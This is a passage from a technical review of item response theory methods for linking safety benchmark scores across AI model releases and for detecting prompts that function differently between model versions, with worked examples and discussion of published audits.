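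Mean-sigma also gives a gap in difficulty the same weight wherever it occurs on the scale. Safety suites contain many items that nearly every model passes. Suppose one such anchor has an estimated difficulty of −6 in one calibration and −8 in the other. A version at θ = 0 has a 0.998 probability of responding safely under the first estimate and 0.9997 under the second, so the gap hardly matters, but mean-sigma counts the full two units.

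Characteristic-curve methods compare probabilities instead. Let P_j(θ) be the curve for anchor j in the old calibration, and P*_j(θ) its curve from the new calibration after A and B have moved it onto the old scale. *Haebara linking* chooses the A and B that minimise

∫ Σ_j [P_j(θ) − P*_j(θ)]² w(θ) dθ

where the weight w(θ) reflects how much each trait level matters. *Stocking–Lord linking* adds up the curves before comparing them:

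∫ [Σ_j P_j(θ) − Σ_j P*_j(θ)]² w(θ) dθ

Stocking–Lord linking matches the sum of the curves, which is the expected total score, so an anchor that has become harder can cancel one that has become easier. That is reasonable if the evaluator only wants comparable totals. Haebara linking penalises each anchor's gap separately. With the three original anchors and equal discriminations, both methods give the same A = 1 and B = 0.5 as mean-sigma, because the curves then coincide exactly.

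### Joint calibration and fixed parameters

*Concurrent calibration* estimates everything at once, so it needs no linking. The analyst puts the responses from both pools into one matrix, leaves blank the items a model did not answer, and estimates a single set of parameters for each anchor. This puts all releases on one scale, but each update changes all the earlier estimates. A developer who published θ = 1.0 for last year's release might have to republish it as 0.9 without anyone having retested that release.

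*Fixed-parameter calibration* keeps the published numbers by holding the anchors at their old parameters and estimating only the new versions and the new items. Like concurrent calibration, it works for a single new release, whereas mean-sigma, Haebara and Stocking–Lord linking need a second set of item difficulties. With one new release and no new items, the analyst holds every item fixed and estimates one θ. Any change in how the items behave then affects the estimate of θ, just as it affects the total score when a developer reruns an unchanged suite.

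*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) tested fixed-parameter calibration on two collections of capability tests, with about 400 models in each. It added datasets one at a time, kept 100 anchor questions from each, and used the anchors to predict models' scores on the full datasets. The predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, about the same as with concurrent calibration, and the error did not grow as the number of datasets increased. Anchors chosen for high discrimination alone did noticeably worse than anchors spread over the range of difficulties.

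The method also needed enough reference models. On one of the collections, 25 gave unstable results, and about 100 were needed for reliable ones. Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order, so their experiment shows that linking errors need not build up but provides less evidence about items that become easier for later models.

### How error builds up over a chain of releases

Suppose an evaluator links calibration 2 to calibration 1, and calibration 3 to calibration 2. Substituting one equation into the other gives

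θ₁ = A₁(A₂θ₃ + B₂) + B₁ = A₁A₂θ₃ + A₁B₂ + B₁

The values of A multiply across links, so if A is 5% too large at each of ten links, the final unit is 63% too large. In the Rasch model, the units are fixed and the shifts add up.

Random error in the shifts depends on whether the anchors change. If every link uses the same anchors, the total shift over two links is

B₁ + B₂ = (m₁ − m₂) + (m₂ − m₃) = m₁ − m₃

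If both links use the same anchors, the middle calibration cancels out, and the chain is as precise as a direct link from 3 to 1. Errors accumulate when each link uses different anchors. In the earlier calculation, with pools of 50 independent models, the shift in one anchor's difficulty had a standard error of about 0.65. Averaging over 80 anchors reduces this to about 0.07 per link, and the combined standard error over ten links is √10 times as large, or about 0.23.

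Systematic error is worse because it adds up across links. If leaked prompts make the anchors 0.1 easier at each link, the estimate for the newest release will be 1.0 too high after ten links, which is more than the whole rise of 0.71 in the 400-prompt example. Adding more anchors does not reduce this error, and neither does using the same anchors throughout.

The Duolingo English Test is a good example from human testing of how to avoid a long chain. Its item bank changes continuously, and software writes many of the new items. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) calibrated four consecutive quarters separately and linked the others directly to the third. They used a version of Haebara linking that limits the influence of anchors with large gaps. Before linking, they fitted a provisional mean-sigma link, removed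 the worst-fitting tenth of the anchors, and repeated this up to five times. To carry the uncertainty of the link into the final estimates, they solved for A and B separately in each of 200 random draws of the item parameters.

The resulting difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single analysis of all the data. Jewsbury and colleagues assume only that the anchors are invariant in aggregate, and consider exact invariance of each anchor unrealistic. The method can discard a minority of drifting anchors, but if most of them drift in the same direction, it will treat the stable ones as outliers. Each quarter also had tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers, more than any AI evaluator has. An evaluator can more easily keep a few old model versions and run them in every new calibration, which ties each calibration directly to the first.

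### GPT-3.5's estimated safety over four versions

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) fitted Rasch models to responses from HELM, Stanford's public collection of model evaluations. They then compared θ estimates for four snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, a large set of prompts covering 314 categories of risk. They concluded that safety improved from January to June 2023 and declined notably in November.

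The first part of that conclusion depends on a wrong date. Snapshot names give a month and day but no year, and the paper dates the 0125 snapshot to January 2023, when OpenAI actually released it in January 2024. The table lists the snapshots in order of release, and its last column shows the result of the Rasch formula for an item of difficulty 0.

| Snapshot | Date in the paper | Release | Estimated θ | Chance of a safe response |
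|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | March 2023 | March 2023 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 0613 | June 2023 | June 2023 | 0.99 | 73% |
| 1106 | November 2023 | November 2023 | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0125 | January 2023 | January 2024 | −0.63 | 35% |

In this order, the estimate rises slightly between March and June 2023 and then falls twice, by 1.62 in total. The corrected series is stronger evidence for tracking successive versions than the original. Truong and colleagues' 2026 Stanford *Roadmap* repeats the series with the same wrong date and uses it to argue that a single evaluation would have missed the decline.

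The decline is probably not due to chance. In the AIR-Bench simulations, 31 well-chosen items were enough for a reliability of 95%, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.22 if trait levels have a standard deviation of 1. Even if each snapshot had answered only 31 such items, the fall of 0.97 between June and November would be about three times the standard error of the difference.

The paper's main text reports no test of whether the items functioned the same way for all four snapshots. It reports that the Rasch models predicted held-out responses well. Across the datasets, a randomly chosen pass got a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen fail 83% of the time. But much of that accuracy came from the estimates of question difficulty, so it is weak evidence about how the items functioned across four versions of one model. The *Roadmap* warns that invariance is "an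 aspiration that holds under correct model specification".

The Rasch model doesn't add much here. In a blog post about the work, Truong and colleagues explain that Rasch estimates and average scores rank models identically when all the models answer the same questions. If the four snapshots did so, their θ values are their average scores on another scale and depend on the same assumptions. The decline could also reflect fewer refusals overall, which would lower the score on harmful prompts but may also mean that the model answers more harmless questions.

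### What saturated items can tell

A suite is *saturated* when nearly every version passes nearly every item. In the two-parameter model, the information that one answer to an item provides about θ is

I = a²P(1 − P)

and the standard error of the estimated θ is 1 / √(ΣI), with the sum taken over all the items. P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At P = 0.99 it is 0.0099, so one item at even odds is worth about 25 items that the version passes 99% of the time. For a suite of 400 equally difficult items with a = 1, the consequences are as follows.

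| Probability of a safe response | Expected unsafe answers | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 0.10 |
| 85% | 60 | 0.14 |
| 92% | 32 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 4 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 1.58 |

A version with a perfect score has no finite estimate, because a higher θ always fits its answers better. Analysts get a finite estimate by adding a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing any answers about which trait levels are plausible. But the prior then largely determines how far above the other versions the version with the perfect score appears.

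Some researchers are more optimistic about using IRT when scores are near the ceiling. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On one of them, a set of 1,000 red-teaming prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but the estimated θ of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The researchers conclude that IRT separates models that appear similarly safe, since models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% can be nearly five units of θ apart.

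Counting failures instead of successes already shows the difference between those two scores, which correspond to 43 unsafe answers and 1 unsafe answer. IRT usefully stretches the top of the scale, but the stretching adds no information. If all the items were equally difficult with a = 1, a second unsafe answer would lower the top model's estimate by about 0.7 before any prior, and the standard error at that level would be about 1. The paper gives the formula for the standard errors but not their values for these models. The two-parameter model can also take account of which items a version failed, although it has to estimate the discriminations from the same 77 models. The rankings by θ and by raw score were almost the same on every benchmark, with correlations of at least 0.97.

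Information can also guide the choice of items. In *adaptive testing*, the evaluator gives each version the item that is most informative at its current estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. On AIR-Bench, 6 items chosen this way from 5,694 produced a ranking of ten held-out models that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full ranking. Six items can therefore be enough to rank very different models, but they are too few to compare successive releases. With a discrimination of 2, they provide at most 6 × 4 × 0.25 = 6 units of information, so the standard error of θ is at least 0.41. The standard error of the difference between two releases is then at least 0.58, which would make even a change of 0.71 hard to detect.

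Repeated sampling improves precision near the ceiling. For a version that scores 99% on 400 items, sampling 50 answers per item instead of one reduces the standard error from 0.50 to 0.07 percentage points. This gives the evaluator a precise estimate of how often the version fails on easy prompts. Predicting its behaviour on hard prompts still requires assuming that the same trait governs both, and the evaluator can only check that by writing harder items.

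### Extending an anchor set with harder items

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) propose a way to add harder items while keeping scores on the same scale. Their method, Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, uses nine open models as a reference panel. Each model answers each candidate item 40 times, and an item becomes an anchor only if at least one model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 293 anchors for refusing harmful requests. The researchers estimated the anchors' difficulties with a Rasch model and kept those values fixed.

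A new model takes an adaptive test made of these anchors. If its θ lies outside the panel's range, a search program combines plain harmful requests with known jailbreak techniques until it finds prompts that the new model refuses about half the time. The nine panel models also answer these prompts, and their answers place the prompts on the existing scale.

The scale was fairly stable when Wang and colleagues removed one panel model at a time and recalibrated the refusal anchors. The median shift in an item's difficulty was 0.12, although one shift in twenty exceeded 0.44. The removed model's θ never moved by more than 0.034, because the errors in hundreds of items largely averaged out. But in all four categories they studied, the typical shift was 2.5 to 3.6 times as large as sampling noise would produce if the Rasch model were correct, which shows that some items have different relative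 difficulties for different models.

Estimates beyond the panel's range are less certain than they look. The strictest panel model scored 1.05 on the refusal scale. Falcon-H1R-7B, which was not in the panel, scored 4.91 in the adaptive test, 3.60 on all the anchors, and 3.28 after the researchers added 47 new items. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.03, but adding the items changed the score by 0.32, about ten times as much. The standard error treats the item difficulties as exactly known, but the panel cannot determine them well at this level because even its strictest model would refuse an item of difficulty 3.3 only about 10% of the time. A developer has the same problem when its newest release scores well above every model in the pool.

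Falcon-H1R-7B also had the lowest estimate of the five new models on the separate scale for answering harmless requests, at −2.20. Keeping the two scales apart prevented its strictness from being mistaken for safety.

An evaluator could also add items without running them on any model, by predicting their difficulty from the text. Truong and colleagues trained such a predictor and found that it worked about as well as ordinary calibration. A prediction from the text cannot account for a leak, however, because a prompt's wording is the same before and after it enters the training data. The researchers also hypothesize that a question may be harder for a model that was trained on less text like it. If so, a developer should expect an item's difficulty to change whenever a new release is trained on new text.

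### One product tested 574 times

Most of these calibrations use models from many developers. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) uses data closer to a series of releases, with 574 test runs of an analytics agent over 52 days while its developers were changing it. The benchmark has 519 questions about data and measures capability, but the design would suit a safety suite equally well. The researchers used the 287 runs from the first 28 days to estimate item parameters and choose questions, and the 287 later runs to check how well a subset of the questions predicted the full score. Splitting by time is a harder and more realistic test than splitting at random, because the parameters have to hold for configurations that did not exist at calibration.

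With 200 of the 519 questions, the average error was 1.79 percentage points for a random selection and 1.40 for a fixed selection spread evenly over the range of difficulties. Adaptive testing had an error of 1.37 points with the Rasch model and 1.03 with a model that allows several traits. The team chose to deploy fixed selections because they are simpler to run and let developers compare the same questions from run to run. A selection calibrated on a single day's 14 runs had an error of 1.41 points, almost as low as that of a selection calibrated on four weeks of data.

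One of the weaker methods saved time by skipping questions with stable results and reusing their usual verdict. Even when it skipped only questions that had the same result in every run of the previous week, the estimated score was off by 0.81 points on average, or about 4 questions out of 519. A saturated question, which every recent version passes, provides little information about small differences between them, but it can still reveal that the next version is broken, so a developer who deletes such questions from a safety suite to save money loses that protection.

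She and Lin recommend recalibrating after any material change to the agent's models, prompts, tools or execution system, and running the full benchmark from time to time. They did not measure how often a partial test would miss a regression. They also treated the full score as the true one, so if half the questions had leaked, the full score and the estimate would have risen together and the error would have stayed small.

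### Linking whole benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single prompts. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. The score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. This is the two-parameter model with a benchmark in place of an item and a percentage in place of a single answer. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models connect their benchmarks.

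The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as usual, and Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, reports that the public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which determines both A and B. The 2025 paper estimated the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. With those values, A is 20 / 0.84 = 23.8, and the original GPT-4, at 1.60, would score 125. A drawback is that revising the estimate for either fixed model changes the score of every model that isn't fixed.

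Like a suite of prompts, the index is less reliable when scores are near the minimum or maximum. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. A single capability number also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

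Linking whole benchmarks requires much less data than linking prompts, but evaluators can't check the link for individual anchors that have drifted, because that requires item-level responses. If they have only one percentage per benchmark, a leak that makes a third of the questions easier looks like higher capability.

A safety index of this kind would also need benchmarks that measure the same trait. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench might both measure refusal strictness, but TruthfulQA would not, since the factor it belonged to in the eight-benchmark study had almost no correlation with strictness. Developers choose which benchmarks to report, so if an index mixed these benchmarks, one release's score might reflect mostly refusals and the next one's mostly truthfulness.

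## Detecting prompts that function differently across versions

Linking puts two pools of models on one scale only if the anchor items work the same way in both. Educational testers check each item for this. An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if people with the same trait level but from different groups have different chances of passing it. An evaluator can run the same check on a safety suite by treating older and newer models as the two groups. A prompt then shows DIF if newer models respond to it safely more or less often than older models with the same tendency to decline harmful requests.

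### Score changes, DIF and drift

Scores on a fixed set of prompts can change a lot from one generation of models to the next. *The Moving Target* (2026) followed four lines of open chat models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) through three generations each on five trust-related benchmarks. Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points between adjacent generations, compared with about 2.2 expected from chance alone, and 19 of the 40 changes were declines. Because these are changes in total scores, they don't show whether the models changed or the prompts began to function differently.

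A large gap between older and newer models on a single prompt can also occur without DIF. Suppose that models in a low-scoring band respond safely to a prompt 40% of the time and models in a high-scoring band 80% of the time, whatever their age. If 30 of 40 older models are in the low band and 30 of 40 newer models are in the high band, the older models average 50% on this prompt and the newer ones 70%. The whole gap comes from the difference in the models' overall scores. Testers call such a gap *impact*, and they look for DIF only in the differences that remain after matching models on overall score.

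DIF is *uniform* if the same group has the advantage at every trait level, for example when a prompt's difficulty falls for newer models. It is *non-uniform* if the advantage switches from one group to the other as the trait rises, which can happen when the prompt's discrimination changes.

The two groups can also be two developers' models. The statistics are the same as for older and newer models, but the consequences differ. If a prompt is easier for Anthropic's models than for equally strict OpenAI models, a leaderboard may rank the two companies wrongly, but each company's own scores can still be compared across versions as long as the gap stays constant. If the prompt became easier for every company's models in 2026, that year's leaderboard may be fair, but every company's comparison across versions is distorted. Testers call a change in an item's difficulty over time *item parameter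 drift*, and it is the kind of DIF that matters for comparing successive releases.

Stable difficulty estimates from a mixed pool of models are weak evidence against drift. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of 2,000 mathematics problems from 35 models, added five more models, and found that the problems' difficulty ranking hardly changed. But the added models supplied only an eighth of the responses, so the pooled estimates would have moved little even if some problems had been much easier for those models. An evaluator has to estimate difficulties separately for older and newer models, or compare the two groups at matched trait levels, to detect drift.

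### One prompt, forty models

The Mantel–Haenszel test makes this comparison without fitting an item response model. It comes from biostatistics, and testers have used it for DIF since the 1980s. The evaluator sorts the models into bands by total score, compares older and newer models within each band, and combines the results. Here are invented results for one prompt, with 10 older and 10 newer models in each of two bands.

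| Band | Older, safe | Older, unsafe | Newer, safe | Newer, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| High | 7 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

The *common odds ratio* compares the older models' odds of a safe response with the newer models' odds, averaged over the bands. With N models in a band,

α = Σ(older safe × newer unsafe / N) / Σ(older unsafe × newer safe / N)

For this prompt,

α = (4×3/20 + 7×1/20) / (6×7/20 + 3×9/20) = 0.95 / 3.45 = 0.275

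A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The ratio here is 0.275, so the newer models' odds of a safe response are about 3.6 times those of older models in the same band. If an older model had a 50% chance of responding safely, a newer model in the same band would have a 78% chance.

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts the ratio to a scale on which zero means no DIF:

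Δ = −2.35 ln α = 3.0

By the usual cut-offs, DIF is negligible if its absolute value is below 1, moderate from 1 to 1.5, and large above 1.5. A value of 1.5 corresponds to a drop from 50% to about 35%. The prompt's DIF is therefore twice the threshold for "large".

The significance test compares the number of safe responses from older models with the number expected if age made no difference. In the low band, 11 of the 20 models responded safely, so the expected number for the 10 older ones is 5.5. In the high band it is 8. The total is 13.5, and the observed number is 11. The variances of the two counts are 1.30 and 0.84, which add up to 2.14. With the standard correction of 0.5 for small samples,

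χ² = (|11 − 13.5| − 0.5)² / 2.14 = 1.9

The result is below the 5% threshold of 3.84, so it is not significant. With only 40 models, an effect this large could easily be due to chance.

Twice as many models with the same proportions would give a χ² of 4.8, which passes the threshold for one prompt. But the evaluator is testing 400 prompts, and about 20 would pass by chance. Dividing the 5% significance level by 400 raises the threshold to about 14.7, and reaching that would take a little over 200 models at these proportions. The models would also have to be independent, and models that share a developer or base model are not.

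Human testing usually has the opposite problem. With thousands of respondents, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so testers use the ETS categories to disregard DIF that is too small to matter. Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková (2026), in *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, simulated tests with sample sizes from 100 to 10,000. A shift of 0.4 in an item's difficulty, which is just below the moderate range for an item of average discrimination, was usually not significant in samples of 500 or fewer, and most AI evaluators have fewer than 500 models.

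The test also needs older and newer models in the same bands, because a band with only one group adds nothing to the sums. A band in which every model responds safely also adds nothing. If a developer's safety training has improved so much that every new model scores above every old one, no band contains both groups and the test cannot compare them.

### Regression and likelihood-ratio tests

The Mantel–Haenszel test can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose older models give 3 safe responses out of 10 in the low band and newer models give 7, while in the high band older models give 9 out of 10 and newer models give 5. The newer models do much better in the low band and much worse in the high band, but the common odds ratio is (3×3 + 9×5) / (7×7 + 1×5) = 54/54 = 1.

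*Logistic regression* can detect this pattern. For each item, the evaluator fits

log-odds of a safe response = β₀ + β₁s + β₂g + β₃sg

where s is the score used for matching and g is 0 for older models and 1 for newer ones. If β₃ is zero, β₂ measures uniform DIF. If β₃ differs from zero, the gap between the groups depends on the score, so the DIF is non-uniform. The evaluator tests each coefficient by checking how much worse the model fits without it.

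In the forty-model example, the DIF is almost uniform on the log-odds scale that these methods use. The newer models' advantage is 1.25 in the low band and 1.35 in the high band. It may look non-uniform in percentage points, at 30 and 20, because percentage gaps shrink near the ceiling.

Both methods treat the observed score as if it were the trait. An *IRT likelihood-ratio test* estimates the trait and the item parameters together. The evaluator fits the response model twice, once with the same parameters for the tested item in both groups, and once with separate parameters for each group. The test statistic is

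G² = 2(ln L_separate − ln L_equal)

where L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed responses under the fitted model. Separate parameters always fit at least as well, so the question is whether they fit better than chance would explain. For a Rasch item, G² must exceed 3.84. For a two-parameter item, the evaluator can test difficulty and discrimination together, with a threshold of 5.99.

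The likelihood-ratio test uses the other items as anchors. If some of them have drifted, its result for the item under study is wrong.

### Purifying the anchors

Suppose an evaluator has five prompts. Between the older and newer models, the log-odds of a safe response rise by 1 on four of the prompts and by 3 on the fifth. If every prompt started at even odds, the probability of a safe response would now be 73% on the first four and 95% on the fifth.

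Matching on the total of all five prompts is roughly the same as comparing each prompt's gain with the average gain of 1.4. The fifth prompt then appears 1.6 too easy for the newer models. The other four appear 0.4 too hard, but only because the fifth raises the average. A difference of 0.4 converts to 0.94 on the ETS scale, just short of moderate DIF.

*Anchor purification* is meant to correct this. The evaluator tests every item, removes the flagged ones from the matching score, recalculates the score, and repeats these steps until the flagged set stops changing. Here the evaluator would remove the fifth prompt in the first round. The average gain of the rest is 1, so the first four prompts now show no DIF and the fifth appears too easy by 2.

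In real data, removing flagged items can change which of the remaining items are flagged. Bechger and Maris (2015), in *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, analysed six items answered by 2,768 trainee teachers in the Netherlands, comparing trainees who had a vocational education with those who came straight from secondary school. Three different methods all flagged items 14, 16, 22 and 24. After Bechger and Maris removed items 14 and 16, all three methods cleared items 22 and 24 and flagged item 3, which had passed the first time. Agreement between the methods therefore did not make the flags reliable, because all three compared each item with the same set of other items, and that set had changed.

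Bechger and Maris conclude that purification does not give a valid test when more than one item has DIF. They also cite evidence that it can increase false alarms and make the results more sensitive to impact.

### Only relative shifts are identified

The deeper problem is that responses alone cannot determine which items drifted. Write the log-odds of a safe response from version v to item i as

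logit P(i,v) = θ(v) − b(i) − δ(i,v)

where b(i) is the item's ordinary difficulty and δ(i,v) is any extra difficulty it has for that version. Choose any number c, and add it to the version's trait and to the extra difficulty of every item for that version:

[θ(v) + c] − b(i) − [δ(i,v) + c] = θ(v) − b(i) − δ(i,v)

If a version becomes stricter by c and the suite becomes harder by c, the probability of every response stays the same. We therefore can't determine c from the responses, however many we collect.

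The comparison between two items is different. For items i and j, the difference in extra difficulty is

[δ(i,v) + c] − [δ(j,v) + c] = δ(i,v) − δ(j,v)

The constant cancels when one item's difficulty is subtracted from another's, so the data can show that one item shifted relative to another. Bechger and Maris therefore define differential item functioning (DIF) as a property of pairs of items and consider it a mistake to test a single item's difficulty.

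The gains of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3 could occur if the trait rose by 1 and the fifth prompt became easier by 2. They could also occur if the trait rose by 3, the first four prompts became harder by 2, and the fifth stayed the same. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, as do infinitely many others, including one in which the trait did not change and all five prompts became easier. If prompts can differ in discrimination, there may be no drift, because the fifth prompt may have three times the discrimination of the others.

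Purification gave the simplest reading, in which only one prompt changed, but it assumes that drifting items are a minority. Bechger and Maris call this assumption an opinion that no data can prove or disprove. They note that under it, an item could have DIF in one test but not in another where most items behave as it does. The assumption may well be wrong for a published safety suite. If four of the five prompts had leaked into the training data and gained 3, and the unleaked one had gained 1, purification would discard the only sound prompt and overstate the rise in the trait by 2.

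Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, give an example in which pupils at the end of primary school and pupils at the start of secondary school answer the same three arithmetic problems. Problem 1 is a subtraction, problem 2 needs the rules on the order of operations, and problem 3 involves fractions. The difference in difficulty between problems 2 and 3 is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of problem 1 relative to them changes. A statistician might choose problems 2 and 3 as anchors because they are the larger stable set. A teacher might choose problem 1, because both groups should find subtraction easy and the other problems depend on what secondary schools teach. Both analyses fit equally well, but half of the secondary pupils reach the pass mark under one and only about 10% under the other.

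Relative difficulties can also shift when the wording stays identical. Bechger and colleagues compared 424 twelve-year-olds who took a 15-item intelligence test on a computer with 572 who took it on paper. The items looked identical in both formats, but their relative difficulties differed by far more than chance would explain. The items fell into about three clusters, of seven, five and three items, and relative difficulties within each cluster stayed roughly the same.

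An evaluator can make the same pairwise comparison for two releases of one model, using repeated answers in place of a group of people. With 1,000 answers from each release, the gain in log-odds for a prompt that rises from 85% to 92% has a standard error of about 0.15. The difference between two such gains has a standard error of about 0.21, so the evaluator would easily detect a prompt whose log-odds rose by 2 more than another prompt's. The comparison could not detect drift that affects every prompt equally, because no prompt would stand out from the rest. The fall of 0.71 on all 400 prompts in the earlier example would therefore be missed, although the same fall on a single Rasch item would count as large DIF on the ETS scale (2.35 × 0.71 = 1.7).

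### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues have applied both dimensionality tests and DIF methods to a safety benchmark, using results for 81 models from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. On three of its four sets of harmful requests, the average pass rate was 92% to 94%, which left too little variation to analyse. The fourth, HarmBench, averaged 67%. Two language models scored each answer, and the researchers counted it as a pass only if both gave full marks. Two of the 400 items dropped out under this rule.

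HarmBench contains 199 direct harmful requests ("standard"), 99 requests set within a longer context, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers compared response models with different numbers of traits by how well they predicted a held-out fifth of the responses, and repeated this five times. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. The last column converts log-loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the observed response.

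| Response model | Traits | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Rasch | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Three-parameter (adds a minimum pass probability) | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two-parameter, any item on any trait | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Two-parameter, one trait per kind of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Two-parameter, one trait per category of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

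The one-trait two-parameter model did worse than the Rasch model, which is a special case of it, so its parameters were probably poorly estimated. The fairer baseline is 0.322. The three-trait model beat that in all five repetitions, but the improvement, from 72% to 77%, is much smaller than the first row suggests.

Copyright accounts for much of the separation. The traits for standard and contextual requests correlated at 0.79 with each other, but only at 0.45 and 0.60 with the copyright trait. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. When they removed the copyright items, using two traits still gave better predictions than using one, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This evidence is weaker because the baseline was again the two-parameter model.

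The researchers tested for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, as these were the only developers with at least eight models each. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated trait and calculated the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio for each item. To set a cut-off, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no DIF and recorded the most extreme item in each. To be flagged, an item had to exceed 95% of these extremes, a strict rule that accounts for the hundreds of items being tested at once.

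Thirteen items passed this cut-off under Mantel–Haenszel and 17 under logistic regression. The developers' average scores were close (87% for OpenAI and 89% for Anthropic), so these differences did not show in the total score. When the researchers matched models separately on standard, contextual and copyright scores, only one item remained under Mantel–Haenszel and two under logistic regression. With separate scores for the seven categories of harm, Mantel–Haenszel flagged two cybercrime items, and logistic regression flagged four cybercrime items and one on misinformation.

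This pattern would appear if the prompts measured a mixture of traits. Suppose two developers' models have the same total score, but the first developer's models refuse more copyright requests and the second's refuse more direct requests. If the evaluator matches the models on total score, the copyright requests seem too easy for the first developer's models and the direct requests too hard. If the evaluator matches them on each kind of request separately, every prompt can function the same way for both developers' models.

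The narrower matching could also hide real DIF. If one developer had trained its models on HarmBench's cybercrime items, their cybercrime scores would rise, and matching on those scores would remove the effect. The identification limit therefore also applies within a single category. Stewart and colleagues accept that their result does not rule out real differences between developers in particular areas.

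Mantel–Haenszel flagged 94 of the 398 items under the single score and 50 under the three narrower scores. With a separate 5% cut-off for each item, chance alone should flag about 20, so even 50 is more than twice the expected number, though related models may account for part of the excess.

To study successive releases, an evaluator would have to divide the same models by date. Of the 21 OpenAI models, only 8 date from before 2025 and 13 from 2025, so both groups would be smaller than those in the forty-model example. Stewart and colleagues doubted that groups of 21 and 11 could support anchor purification, so they did not attempt it. A study of drift would therefore need many more models from each period, with enough overlap in their scores on each kind of request. It would also have to match models on those separate scores, because newer models may have improved by different amounts on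 copyright and direct requests, and that difference would look like drift if models were matched on a single score.

### Near-tied models

A few items with DIF can matter a great deal when two models' scores are close, though they hardly matter when one model is far ahead. Small gaps are common between successive releases. The last two scores for OpenAI's Instant model, for instance, were less than one percentage point apart.

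Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested such gaps on five capability benchmarks. They used thousands of open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families, uploaded by many different owners. After adjusting for several traits, they estimated how much each item favoured one family over another. After three rounds of purification, they kept the half of the items with the least DIF and weighted them to preserve the benchmark's mix of topics and difficulty. They selected the items using models from half of the owners, then applied the selection to models from the other half.

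The overall rankings stayed much the same, but when two models from different families had been within one point of each other, their order often changed.

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed, low-DIF items | Pairs reversed, random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The random selections had the same length and the same mix of topics and difficulty, so choosing items by their DIF reversed many more pairs on four benchmarks than shortening the test alone would have. The size of this excess depends on the adjustment method, and it fell from 17–29 points to 8–23 points with a more direct multidimensional model.

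Pairs from the same family, which are more like successive releases, also reversed about 10 points more often than under random selection on the same four benchmarks. Some of the effect therefore comes from changing which items are selected, not from differences between families.

The reversals do not show which order is correct. Zheng and Yang say that their low-DIF items do not define a better measure and that the results do not justify deleting the rest. No family gained consistently across benchmarks. The researchers also had two language models compare 250 high-DIF items with matched controls, with the labels hidden, and found no broad content feature that reliably separated the two groups. Evaluators may therefore be unable to identify high-DIF items just by reading them.

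To compare releases, an evaluator would have to group models by generation rather than by family. The evaluator could use earlier generations to select prompts with little drift, then compare the two latest releases on that fixed selection. If the releases' order changed far more often than under random selections, a one-point gap on the full suite would not be good evidence of progress. The method would still miss a shift common to all the prompts, and it assumes that future drift will affect the same prompts as past drift. The closest work on generations that Zheng and Yang cite is a Stanford course project by Keao Xu (2026), which uses a capability leaderboard and, by their account, has no held-out validation.

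### Anchors across languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) used explicit anchors to look for items whose difficulty changes in translation. The study tested 102 models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 general-knowledge questions in seven languages. All the models were open and had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

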